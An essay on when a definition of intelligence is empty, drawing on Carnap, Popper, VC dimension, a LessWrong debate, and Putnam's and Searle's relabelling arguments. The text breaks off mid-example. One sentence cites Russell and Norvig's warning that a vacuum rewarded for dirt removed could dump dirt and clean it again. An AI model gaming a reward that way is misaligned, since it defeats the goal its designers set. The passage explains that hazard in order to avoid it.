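# When a definition of intelligence is empty, and how to tell

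## What a definition of intelligence is, and what it means for one to be empty

A definition of intelligence states what a person, an animal or a machine must be or do to count as intelligent, or as more intelligent than another. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many, and by 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy. Some are extremely broad. Suppose someone defines intelligence as turning inputs into outputs. A thermostat qualifies because it turns a temperature into a switch position, and so does a pocket calculator. A falling stone also qualifies, with the height of the drop as input and the time until it lands as output. Nothing obvious fails to qualify, so calling a system intelligent in this sense says nothing about it. Such a definition is *empty* because it does not separate possible cases that qualify from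 those that don't. A definition can also be empty because nothing could satisfy it.

Definitions of roughly this breadth exist in print. Itoh (2025), in *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as an entity with structures for taking in information or matter, processing it, and putting it out again. Itoh sees where this leads. Wind blows on a pile of sand, the grains rearrange themselves, some of them fall off, and the pile is intelligent. Itoh then rewrites the definition in set theory, where having the three structures amounts to gaining elements from outside, losing elements to the outside and shifting elements around within, and concedes that the sand still passes. (Strictly speaking the definition isn't quite empty. The universe as a whole fails it, having no outside to take anything from.)

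Itoh argues that the breadth does no harm in practice, since nobody who wants to build an intelligent system would start from sand. Builders surely wouldn't, but they avoid sand because they already have a sense of what intelligence is, which the definition omits.

### Five terms

An *input-output mapping*, or mapping for short, is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. For example, a thermostat might register cold, mild or hot and switch the heating on or off. There are two possible outputs for each of the three inputs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings, including one that turns the heating on only when the room is hot.

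An agent's *policy* maps each possible history of observations to an action. The usual example comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. A vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A table of that policy covering every sequence of up to ten observations has about 1.4 million rows.

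The *environment* is the rule that determines what observations and rewards an agent receives after each action. In the vacuum world, sucking cleans the agent's square, and moving right from the left square takes the agent to the right square.

A *reward function* specifies a goal by giving each outcome or action a number. Russell and Norvig suggest one point for each clean square at each time step. They warn against rewarding the amount of dirt removed, because the machine could then gain points by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

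The *description length* of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The 1.4-million-row table has a short description because the one-line rule above generates all of it. If someone instead tossed coins to choose one of the four actions for each row, almost certainly no program much shorter than 2.8 million bits, or two bits per row, would reproduce the table. The exact figure depends slightly on the programming language.

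Russell and Norvig's notion of an agent is nearly as broad as the input-output definition. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, slides adapted from their book, lists thermostats next to humans. Russell and Norvig write that one could view a calculator as an agent too, but that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". I2AI's course page *Environments & Agents* likewise says that a calculator is technically an agent, but that viewing it as one doesn't help anyone design one. This breadth is not a problem, because "agent" here only sets out the range of cases. After laying out all the ways to fill in the table, Russell and Norvig ask what makes an agent "good or bad, intelligent or stupid". They would have no reason to ask this if having a policy were already enough for intelligence.

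### Kinds of definition

How much a fault matters depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds. A *descriptive* definition reports how people use a word, so a poor fit with usage counts against it. A *stipulative* definition assigns a meaning that need not match earlier use; the encyclopedia's example is the made-up word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. A *real* definition states the nature of the thing itself, as chemists did for gold by studying it.

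The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. Someone giving an explication keeps the word's central uses and stipulates whether it applies in other cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers "planet" as an example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine familiar planets kept their status, and Pluto lost it.

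Most definitions of intelligence offered to science are explications, since the other kinds don't serve the purpose. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the observation that a definition influences the path of the research. A report of usage is a bad guide because the dictionary meaning of "AI", Wang remarks, is whatever AI researchers have been doing, and a project that adopted this as its goal would end in chaos. A free stipulation would define something nobody had asked about. A real definition needs agreed samples to study, and while a chemist can gather samples of gold before knowing what gold is, the dispute over intelligence is largely about which samples to gather.

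Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recalls the psychologist Edwin Boring's proposal that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. Boring meant it as a starting point until further observation allowed researchers to extend it.

Legg and Hutter's work is an example of explication. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they draw an informal working definition from what existing definitions have in common. They admit that some researchers will disagree with it, but say it can be expressed mathematically. In their best-known wording, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

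### How a definition could be falsifiable

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) lists "falsifiable" among the properties a definition of intelligence should have. An immediate objection is that a definition isn't true or false, so nobody could falsify it. A stipulation establishes no new facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody should be able to learn something new about the moon by stipulating what a word means. The objection also applies to explications. Carnap held that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another.

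The objection is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that the demand needs restating. What *On the Definition of Intelligence* asks for under this heading is a clear distinction between intelligent and non-intelligent systems on the basis of something measurable. That comes to two demands, neither of which requires the definition itself to be true or false:

1. The definition must divide the possible cases.
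2. Statements made with it, such as "this system is intelligent" or "A is more intelligent than B", must be able to turn out wrong.

All eight of the thermostat's mappings turn inputs into outputs, so the input-output definition makes "this thermostat is intelligent" true however badly the installer wired it. The definition also gives no respect in which one mapping could be more intelligent than another. If we instead define an intelligent thermostat as one that heats when the room is cold and doesn't when it is hot, only two of the eight mappings qualify, and they differ only in what they do when the room is mild. How much such a condition rules out can be expressed in bits. An owner who calls the thermostat intelligent in this sense may find on the first cold morning that they were wrong. This is still a weak account of intelligence, because separating the cases is only the minimum a definition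 should do.

A definition can separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones and still leave no way to correct a mistaken classification. Suppose intelligence is defined as an inner spark that never affects anything its owner does. Some possible systems have the spark and others lack it, but no observation could show that someone had classified a system wrongly. The requirement that statements about intelligence be correctable rules out this definition. It also applies to denials, so "this stone is not intelligent" must be a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

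The word "possible" matters too, because a definition can fit everything that exists without being empty. Every computer built so far weighs less than the Moon, so "weighs less than the Moon" doesn't separate any existing computer from any other. It still isn't empty, because a heavier computer is conceivable and the description would be false of it. Similarly, a theorist who believes that everything in nature is intelligent to some degree is making a bold claim, and possibly a discovery, if their definition leaves room for things that aren't intelligent, but not if everything is intelligent by definition.

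### Emptiness and other faults

People often call a definition of intelligence "meaningless" when it has some other fault, most commonly vagueness. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and it is fair to ask how hard they must be. Chen makes the same complaint about definitions that rely on "complex" problems, since a problem that is complex for one solver may be routine for another. But a vague definition still clearly includes some cases and excludes others, which an empty definition does not do.

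Circularity is a different fault. "Intelligence is what intelligent beings use when they think" relies on the word it is meant to define, so it never settles what the definition applies to. Some definitions look circular but don't have this fault. Mathematicians define powers in terms of lower powers, by the rule *m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *m*ⁿ × *m*, and because they also fix *m*⁰ = 1, the calculation always ends.

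A definition can also fail to match how people use the word. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This meets both demands, since it divides runners precisely and anyone with a stopwatch can correct a false claim, but it isn't about intelligence. The mismatch is milder for definitions based on adaptation to an environment, which according to Chen include bacteria and viruses. Such definitions may well be too broad, but they aren't empty, because they still exclude things like stones.

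A definition can also be empty because nothing satisfies it, usually because it requires too much. Suppose an agent counts as intelligent only if it finds the prize on the first attempt in every environment. In one environment the prize is behind the left door, in another it is behind the right door, and the agent observes nothing beforehand that would tell them apart. Whichever door it chooses, it fails in one of the environments, and choosing by coin toss doesn't guarantee success in either. No policy satisfies the definition, so calling a system "not intelligent" is as uninformative as calling the stone "intelligent" was.

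Russell and Norvig avoid this problem by defining a rational agent as one that achieves the best *expected* performance given what it has observed, because nobody could build an agent that always takes the action that turns out best. In their example, a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend has acted rationally even though a cargo door falls off an airliner and kills him.

In computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, a property of programs is *trivial* if every program has it or no program has it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this theory to ask when anyone could decide whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as intelligence. A trivial trait is easy to decide, because the judge can give the same answer for every machine without looking at any of them. A handy way to recognise an empty definition in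 practice is therefore to check whether it can be applied correctly without looking at the machine.

A definition can be empty over one range of cases and informative over another. For example, a definition that requires a human childhood separates people from stones but classifies every machine as unintelligent, so it is no use for comparing machines. Wang rejects this sort of definition because it rules out non-human intelligence by stipulation.

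### What makes an explication a good one

Carnap drew up four requirements in 1950, when he was looking for an exact concept of probability. A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition*, a page from an online book, reproduces them in full. In brief:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable. Zoologists' "fish" leaves out whales.
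2. Exactness: the rules for using the concept are exact, so that it connects with other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: the concept helps researchers to formulate many general statements, such as empirical laws.
4. Simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

These criteria conflict. An exact and simple definition tends to depart from the everyday meaning of the word, while one that stays faithful to it may be too imprecise to support any laws. Fruitfulness is also harder to assess than it sounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carnap never explained how to count general statements, even though trivial rewording can turn one into endlessly many.

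The philosopher Peter Strawson raised a more basic worry. He argued that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is to "change the subject" and leave the original question unanswered. This is a serious problem for definitions of intelligence. If a researcher redefines the word, shows that a machine meets the new definition, and then tells the public that the machine is intelligent, people will understand the claim in the old sense, for which they have been given no evidence. Keeping the new definition similar to the everyday concept reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The gap between the claim people hear and the evidence for it is widest with the input-output definition, because a stone would also meet that definition.

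Wang adapts the four requirements to intelligence by saying that a good working definition should be similar to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. In the longer report version, Wang explains that a definition similar to common usage has to cover normal human beings and leave room for animals and machines, but should not be as broad as possible, since that would make it "vacant and trivial". It should exclude an ordinary sorting program, for instance, because most people don't regard one as intelligent. For Wang, a fruitful definition helps someone building an AI system decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.

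Chen applies the same four requirements to six existing definitions, aiming to compare people and machines fairly. Chen judges each definition but does not give a numbered ranking.

| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test score | Exact wording, long record in psychology | Leaves out infants and animals; a machine's score may not carry over to other tasks |
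| Solving complex problems | Simple, close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no fixed meaning across solvers |
| Maximising reward | Simple, productive in AI research | No common scale for the rewards of people and machines |
| Adapting to environments | Simple, popular among experts | Too broad; nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | Testable | Children would outrank adults |
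| Predicting accurately | Simple, easy to test | Admits weather-forecasting systems; ignores what anyone does with the prediction |

Chen rates prediction highest and repairs it by adding that an intelligent system must also benefit from its predictions, accepting that this makes the definition somewhat less simple. Wang used the same requirements but arrived at a definition based on adaptation, which Chen places in the group criticised as too broad. The requirements organise the argument but don't settle it because, as Wang says, researchers usually agree that all four matter but each decides subjectively how much weight to give them.

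None of the four criteria is about emptiness, so it is not obvious how the input-output definition would score. Few definitions are simpler. It is also exact if exactness means having no doubtful cases, but it fails Wang's version, which requires a boundary. On similarity, it includes every person and animal that people call intelligent, but it also includes everything they call unintelligent. Someone who tested it only on things people call intelligent would never notice a problem.

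An empty definition is not fruitful at all. If every system counts as intelligent, a law of the form "all intelligent systems do X" becomes "all systems do X", and science could drop the word "intelligent" without loss. Yet Wang describes the final choice among definitions as a compromise, something like a weighted sum, so an empty definition could still beat a serious but complicated rival by scoring high on simplicity and exactness. Emptiness therefore has to disqualify a definition before any weighing begins.

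## Check that the definition excludes something

The case against a definition that everything satisfies is short. Suppose that having any input-output mapping at all makes a system intelligent.

1. Every system that turns inputs into outputs has some mapping, so every such system is intelligent.
2. Someone who learns that a particular system is intelligent can't cross any mapping off the list of those it might have.
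3. They therefore have no reason to change their expectations about what the system will do with any input.
4. Having a mapping doesn't come in degrees, so they can't rank one system above another either.

The point about expectations holds whatever the person believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system has mapping *f*, given that it is intelligent, is

P(*f* | intelligent) = P(intelligent | *f*) × P(*f*) / P(intelligent).

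Under this definition, the system is certain to be intelligent with or without *f*. P(intelligent | *f*) and P(intelligent) both equal 1, so learning that the system is intelligent does not change the probability of *f*.

When a shop assistant calls a thermostat intelligent, people seem to learn something because they assume the word means more than "it has outputs", perhaps that the thermostat learns the household's habits. If the assistant explained that this was all it meant, they could conclude nothing from the description.

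### Counting the mappings

Most definitions exclude something, and in a small enough world we can count how much. Suppose a device has three inputs and one output, each of which is 0 or 1. There are eight possible combinations of inputs, and each can produce either output, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mappings. One of these is majority rule, where the output matches at least two of the three inputs. Someone might define intelligence in this world as following the majority, and would then have to decide how strictly to require it.

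If the device has to give the majority for at least six of the eight combinations, the definition admits the one mapping without errors, the 8 mappings with one error and the 28 with two. That makes 37. The content of the definition in bits is

content = log₂(*N* / *M*),

where *N* is the number of possible mappings and *M* the number that the definition admits. Each bit halves the list. Here the content is log₂(256/37), or about 2.8 bits.

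| Requirement | Mappings admitted | Content in bits | Chance of the majority output for a given combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has outputs for its inputs | 256 | 0 | 50% |
| Majority for at least 1 of the 8 | 255 | 0.006 | 50.2% |
| Majority for at least 6 of the 8 | 37 | 2.8 | 78% |
| Majority for at least 7 of the 8 | 9 | 4.8 | 89% |
| Majority for all 8 | 1 | 8 | 100% |
| Gives both 0 and 1 for the same combination | 0 | Unlimited | Undefined |

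The last column shows what to expect from a device if you know only that it meets the requirement. For example, 29 of the 37 mappings with at most two errors give the majority output for 000, and the count is also 29 for each of the other combinations.

Requiring only one correct output excludes a single mapping, the one that always sides with the minority. That definition is almost empty, so passing this check shows little. More content doesn't necessarily make a definition better either, since "sides with the minority for all eight" also has eight bits.

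These figures give every mapping equal weight, which is convenient but not very realistic, since engineers build majority circuits far more often than most of the other 255. In general, a definition's content is −log₂ of the total weight of the mappings it admits. If majority rule had a weight of 1/16 instead of 1/256, learning that a device follows it would provide four bits instead of eight. The zero in the first row doesn't depend on the exact weights. As long as every mapping has some weight, a definition has zero content exactly when it admits them all, so you can check whether it is empty without choosing the weights.

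The list also has to suit the definition. All 256 entries describe behaviour, but a definition could depend on what the device is made of, or on whether it computes its answers or reads them from a lookup table. Such a definition would admit every mapping and still exclude some devices, so measuring its content would require a list of kinds of device instead of mappings.

### What a statement forbids

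Measuring a claim by what it excludes is an established idea in the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) held that "the more a statement forbids, the more it says" about the world of experience. He defined a statement's empirical content as the set of possible observations that would refute it. On a scale of falsifiability, a tautology such as "it is raining or it isn't" gets 0, a contradiction gets 1, and any statement that experience could refute falls somewhere in between. Popper was writing about theories, but the scale also applies to the statement "this device is intelligent" once intelligence has been defined. Under the input-output definition, that statement falls close to 0.

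Popper distrusted attempts to put a number on every statement, because any such scale has to include something arbitrary. He instead compared two statements only when everything that would refute one would also refute the other. "Majority for at least seven" forbids everything that "majority for at least six" forbids, and more, so it has more content whatever the weights. But some mappings satisfy "copies the first input for at least six of the eight" and fail "majority for at least seven", and some do the reverse, so Popper would call these two requirements non-comparable. The formula still ranks them, giving the first 2.8 bits and the second 4.8, but only because it uses equal weights. Popper's method also works better when the list is infinite, as it is for an agent whose history of observations can grow without limit. *N* and *M* may then both be infinite, but one set of policies can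 still contain another.

Carnap was more willing to calculate, and with the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel he looked for a measure of how much information a sentence carries by virtue of its meaning. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), they imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. If we learn that one named inhabitant is a young man and another a young woman, four results remain open, and the information comes to log₂(64/4) = 4 bits. This is the formula used above for the device. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also discuss what happens when every possibility has equal weight. Suppose the device has given the majority output for seven combinations and we are about to try the eighth. Two of the 256 mappings fit what we have seen, and they have the same weight, so the chance of an eighth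 majority output is still 50%. Because equal weights would make it impossible to learn from experience, Carnap and Bar-Hillel reject them as a final account of inductive reasoning, but keep them for cases where easy calculation matters more.

Their measure gives a contradiction infinite information because "it is too informative to be true". Many philosophers have found this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a rival theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who counts only true statements as information, so contradictions carry none. The oddity does little harm when the measure is applied to definitions. If nothing can satisfy a definition, the only statement people can make with it is "this system is not intelligent", which carries zero bits. A usable definition therefore needs an information content that is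 finite and greater than zero.

A statement with no content can still surprise people. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assign zero information to "17 × 19 = 323" but grant that some people might learn a good deal from it in a psychological sense. Similarly, someone might be surprised that a pile of sand meets a published definition of intelligence, but they would have learned something only about the definition, not about sand.

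Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, similarly advises people to ask what a belief leads them to expect, and preferably what it leads them to think will not happen. For the device, this means looking at the last column of the table. An owner who believes that the device follows the majority for at least six combinations should bet on the majority output at odds of 29 to 8, while one who believes only that it has outputs should accept nothing worse than even odds.

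### "Magic" and "fast"

Some people suspect that the word "intelligence" is empty even in ordinary use. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, argues that it explains about as much as "magic" and offers two exercises to show this. The first is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses anything. An AI that will take over the world "by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes an AI that will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, and the reader loses no information. The second is to replace the word with "magic". If superhuman magic would explain the same outcomes equally well, XiXiDu reasons, then "intelligence" didn't explain them either.

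Another contributor, Yvain, replied that "intelligent" works like "fast". If someone says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we learn that it didn't win because it had a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. Someone who says that General Lee won battles through intelligence denies that he won them through luck, superior numbers or better weapons. The deepest explanation available would involve muscles in the cheetah's case and brain cells in Lee's, but people rarely want that.

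Another commenter found a flaw in the deletion exercise. It works on the nanotechnology sentence because that sentence already names the method. But the claim might instead be that the AI will win by doing something nobody can foresee. Few of the countless unforeseeable actions lead to taking over the world, so the AI needs some ability to pick one that does, and "intelligence" is a name for that ability.

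The commenters were less sure how anyone could tell intelligence from luck. A general of ordinary skill has a one in sixteen chance of winning four evenly matched battles in a row. Yvain, starting from equal odds of skill and luck, put the probability that a general with such a streak was skilled at 93%. (If a skilled general always wins, it is 16/17, or about 94%.) The commenter who had raised the example objected that this ignores how the general came to our attention. In an army with many generals, somebody is likely to have a winning streak, and that is the general people hear about. Another commenter suggested writing down predictions in advance. That seems right to me, because an ordinary general has an even chance of winning the fifth battle whatever happened in the first four, while a skilled one should keep winning.

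 The word "intelligent" thus forbids something, namely a long run of later defeats in even battles.

XiXiDu's exercises expose sentences in which the word adds nothing. Under the input-output definition they would expose every sentence, since deleting a description that is true of everything never loses information. But they don't show that the everyday word always adds nothing. As Yvain pointed out, you can read Clausewitz's *On War* to a dog and it will still make a terrible general, and people expect this because they think dogs are less intelligent than humans. XiXiDu also treated a word that explains nothing as if it had no content, and another commenter's example shows the difference. Before modern chemistry, people could describe iron ore only as rock of a certain appearance that yields iron when treated in a certain way. Calling a rock iron ore didn't explain why it would yield iron,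 but it let people predict that it would, which is enough to give the term content.

In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu granted the word some explanatory power and fell back on a narrower claim, that it is too vague for estimating how likely or how large an AI's advantage would be. XiXiDu compared it to "tech", which *Star Trek* writers put in early drafts of scripts for consultants to replace with jargon later. This objection is that the word has too little content, which is different from having none. One commenter imagined answering "Where are my keys?" with "Your keys exist!" The answer is almost useless, but it rules out that someone has destroyed them. XiXiDu has a point about the narrower claim, which the cheetah example doesn't address. "Fast" explains why the cheetah won, but we would need the animals' speeds to predict the margin.

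### Properties that everything has

Every ordinary object has a speed and a temperature, but physicists don't consider either concept empty. This raises a difficulty for the check, because perhaps everything can likewise be intelligent to some degree, and a definition is no worse for including everything.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, quotes the engineer James Albus, who asked for a definition of intelligence that would cover everything from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* accepts that a working definition may be imprecise, but adds that a term is "useless if it carries no information". It starts from Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals across many environments, then divides by the resources used, so if two agents are equally successful,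 the one that uses fewer resources counts as more intelligent.

The objection is sound, so the test for a graded definition should be whether particular values exclude anything. "Has a temperature" excludes no ordinary object, but "has a temperature of 80 °C" excludes nearly all of them. Similarly, we can score each mapping of the three-input device by the number of combinations for which it gives the majority. Every mapping has a score between 0 and 8, so knowing only that a mapping has a score gives zero bits of information. A score of exactly 7 leaves eight mappings, which gives five bits, and a score of 4 leaves seventy, which gives about 1.9. On average, learning the score of a randomly chosen mapping gives about 2.5 bits. A graded definition is empty only if it gives every possible system the same value, or gives no values at all.

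Saying that everything is intelligent "to some degree" doesn't keep the input-output definition from being empty, because the definition gives no way to measure the degree. Adding a scale, such as the number of different inputs a system can tell apart, would give the definition some content. But a good camera might then score higher than the person using it, and it would be hard to say what the scale had to do with intelligence.

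Graded definitions also make it unclear what "this system is intelligent" means. All soup has a temperature, so when people call soup hot, they mean that it is above a rough threshold, which would be different for steel. Someone who uses a graded definition and calls a system intelligent should likewise give a threshold or a comparison.

### A framework is not a definition

Russell and Norvig's textbook provides another apparent counterexample. Their *agent function* can be any policy, but like their notion of an agent, it only sets out the range of cases. In the formula, it supplies *N*, and other concepts narrow the list. Singling out one table for the vacuum cleaner takes roughly 2.8 million bits. Calling the machine an agent supplies none of them, while calling it rational supplies a great many, since few policies achieve the best expected performance. It is therefore a mistake to argue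 that a system is intelligent because it has an agent function, since every system on the list has one.

### Being able to compute anything

Appealing to universality is a more tempting way to give a broad definition some substance. A system is *Turing-complete* if it could run any computer program, given unlimited memory and time. In Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, Carson Johnston tries defining intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively while interacting with an environment. On this definition, a system is more intelligent the more functions it can carry out, so Johnston suggests Turing-completeness could mark the maximum. Even a system with one function would have a little intelligence if it performed that function flexibly. Johnston presents this as an idea in progress and concedes it may be "too deflationary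 to be useful".

The definition isn't empty, since an ordinary pocket calculator isn't Turing-complete and a stone shows no obvious flexibility. But almost every programming language is Turing-complete, and so are the rules of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A laptop printing zeros forever has the same universal hardware as one playing excellent chess, so universality can't explain why playing chess is more intelligent than printing zeros.

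Suppose the three-input device has eight switches, each setting the output for one combination of inputs, so that its owner can give it any of the 256 mappings. If you know this but can't see the switches, you know nothing about what the device will do next, because all eight bits of information about its behaviour are in the switch settings. The statement "It can have any mapping" excludes some devices, such as one with a jammed switch, which can be set to only 128 mappings. But it excludes them because of the mappings they can't be set to, and doesn't specify which mapping a working device has now.

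Someone might answer that intelligence lies precisely in what a system can become. That is a reasonable view, and Johnston's insistence on flexibility and adaptation points towards it. In that case the device has to set its own switches in response to what happens to it. It needs a rule for doing so, and some rules are terrible. One would flip a switch after every correct answer. A rule of this sort is itself a mapping, from histories to settings, so we are back to asking which mapping the system has. (The no-free-lunch theorem adds that, averaged over all possible tasks, no learning rule beats any other.)

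The same issue came up under *The Futility of Intelligence*. XiXiDu argued that if humans are Turing-complete, an AI could be faster and less biased than we are but couldn't surpass us the way we surpass dogs. A commenter agreed that a person with pen and paper can in principle imitate any computer, but replied that this doesn't make the person's own way of thinking a good one. The commenter argued that what matters is the algorithm the person actually runs, and that much better ones may exist. The commenter added that speed alone could matter enormously, and that Turing-completeness ignores speed because it sets no limit on time.

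People sometimes draw a similar conclusion from the *universal approximation theorem*. In one standard version, a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, given enough units and the right weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). The theorem guarantees that such weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a particular network has them. A network with random weights belongs to the same family as one that translates Japanese, and the weights, like the switches, determine what each one does.

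### When a class can fit anything

Machine learning researchers recognise the ability to fit anything as a hazard. A learning program chooses from a class of hypotheses, and if the class is too rich, some hypothesis in it will match the training data whatever the data are. The match is then no reason to expect good predictions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis devised a measure of this richness, the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points for which some hypothesis in the class matches the labels however the points are labelled.

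Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, explain the VC dimension with points on a flat surface, each labelled plus or minus, and a straight line meant to separate the two kinds. If three points don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate them however they are labelled. Any four points can be labelled so that no straight line separates them. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three. When the dimension is finite, statisticians can use it, together with the sample size and the error on the sample, to calculate a probable minimum accuracy on new data from the same source. If it is infinite, they can't give such a guarantee. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to richness, because a family of sine waves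 with a single parameter can match any labelling of as many points as you like, if the points are suitably placed.

A definition of intelligence also picks out a class of mappings, so it has a VC dimension. For the three-input device, "majority for all eight" has dimension 0. Allowing one error raises it to 1, and allowing two raises it to 2, because there are then two input combinations for which every pattern of outputs is still possible. With two errors allowed, three wrong outputs are enough to show that a device isn't intelligent. The input-output definition has dimension 8, the maximum, because it allows every pattern of outputs for all eight combinations, so no series of tests could show that a device falls outside it.

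This closely resembles Popper's falsifiability, and the two agree exactly in the device, but Corfield and colleagues show that they can differ. Popper's own measure of dimension depends on the smallest number of observations that could refute a theory, whereas the VC dimension depends on the largest number that the class can always accommodate. Three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus are enough to refute the claim that a straight line separates the labels, so Popper's dimension for lines is two, while the VC dimension is three. Widening the domain also affects the two measures differently. For Popper, a theory about all heavenly bodies is easier to refute than one about planets alone, because there are more places to look for a counterexample, whereas adding points to a classification problem can only raise the VC dimension or leave it unchanged. Corfield and colleagues suggest that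 the difference reflects two kinds of learning. Popper had in mind scientists who look for the observation most likely to refute a theory, while the standard VC results concern data the learner does not choose. Popper's approach is more useful for testing a definition of intelligence, because a tester can usually choose which inputs to try.

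## Fix how a system's inputs and outputs are read before judging it

A tester who chooses which inputs to try has to know what counts as an input. The three-input device had inputs and outputs of 0 and 1, but a real device has voltages, and someone has to decide which voltage counts as 1. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts counts as 1, the circuit computes AND, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts counts as 0, the same circuit computes OR.

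A *labelling* is a rule for which physical states count as which inputs and outputs. If the judge may choose the labelling after seeing the device, a definition that excludes nearly everything in theory can exclude nothing in practice. The strictest majority definition admits one mapping out of 256, so it has eight bits of content. The table shows how much of that content remains as the judge gets more freedom to choose the labelling.

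| What the judge may choose afterwards | Mappings that can pass | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 8 |
| Which voltage means 1, separately for each of the four wires | 8 | 5 |
| Which physical input counts as which of the eight combinations | 70 | 1.9 |
| The same, and what the output voltage means after each input | 256 | 0 |

With the third kind of freedom, any device that gives a high output for four of the eight inputs and a low output for the other four can pass as a majority device. With the fourth, a high output can mean 1 after some inputs and 0 after others, so every device can pass.

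### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of internal states and a table of which state follows which. Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, then either rocks have minds or that view is wrong.

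Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument for an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B:

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its complete physical state, down to the last particle, never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
2. Let *s*₁ be the collection of all the complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. Since no complete state repeats, these collections don't overlap.
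3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. Label *a* as A and *b* as B, and the rock has done what the automaton does.

The same recipe works for any other sequence of states. It relies on letting any collection of physical states count as a single state of the machine, however little its members have in common, and on letting the judge choose the collections after seeing what the rock did.

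Putnam did not think we could also label inputs and outputs arbitrarily. For automata that have them, he argued only that an object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers compares a machine that answers 0 to everything with one that works out whether each input is a prime number and then answers 0 either way. If Putnam was right, the first machine also implements the second.

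### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle went further with less argument. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs.

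Searle did not say how to find the pattern. He assumed that a wall has enough moving molecules for some pattern of them to match the program. He also assumed that a match is enough for the wall to be running the program, because the textbook definition of a computer requires only states that someone could treat as 0s and 1s. He made no exception for inputs and outputs, so the keystrokes and the text on the screen would presumably have to be patterns of molecules too.

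Neither philosopher was defining intelligence, but their arguments apply to any definition that requires a system to compute something. Curtis-Trudel illustrates the problem with a robot that has to find its way through an obstacle course. If any labelling will do, the robot is running every route-finding program at once. Some of these programs would send it left and others right, so knowing that it runs one of them doesn't help anyone predict its path. But whatever path it takes, one of the programs will fit that path afterwards. Recent definitions have to deal with this problem too. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts only outputs that nobody could predict from one another, partly to rule out Putnam's relabelling.

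### A stone that computes exclusive-or

*Exclusive-or* takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a stone lies in the morning sun and warms from 10 °C to 13 °C, and someone labels its temperatures like this:

| Temperature | Counts as the inputs | Counts as the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 11 °C | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 12 °C | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 13 °C | 1, 1 | 0 |

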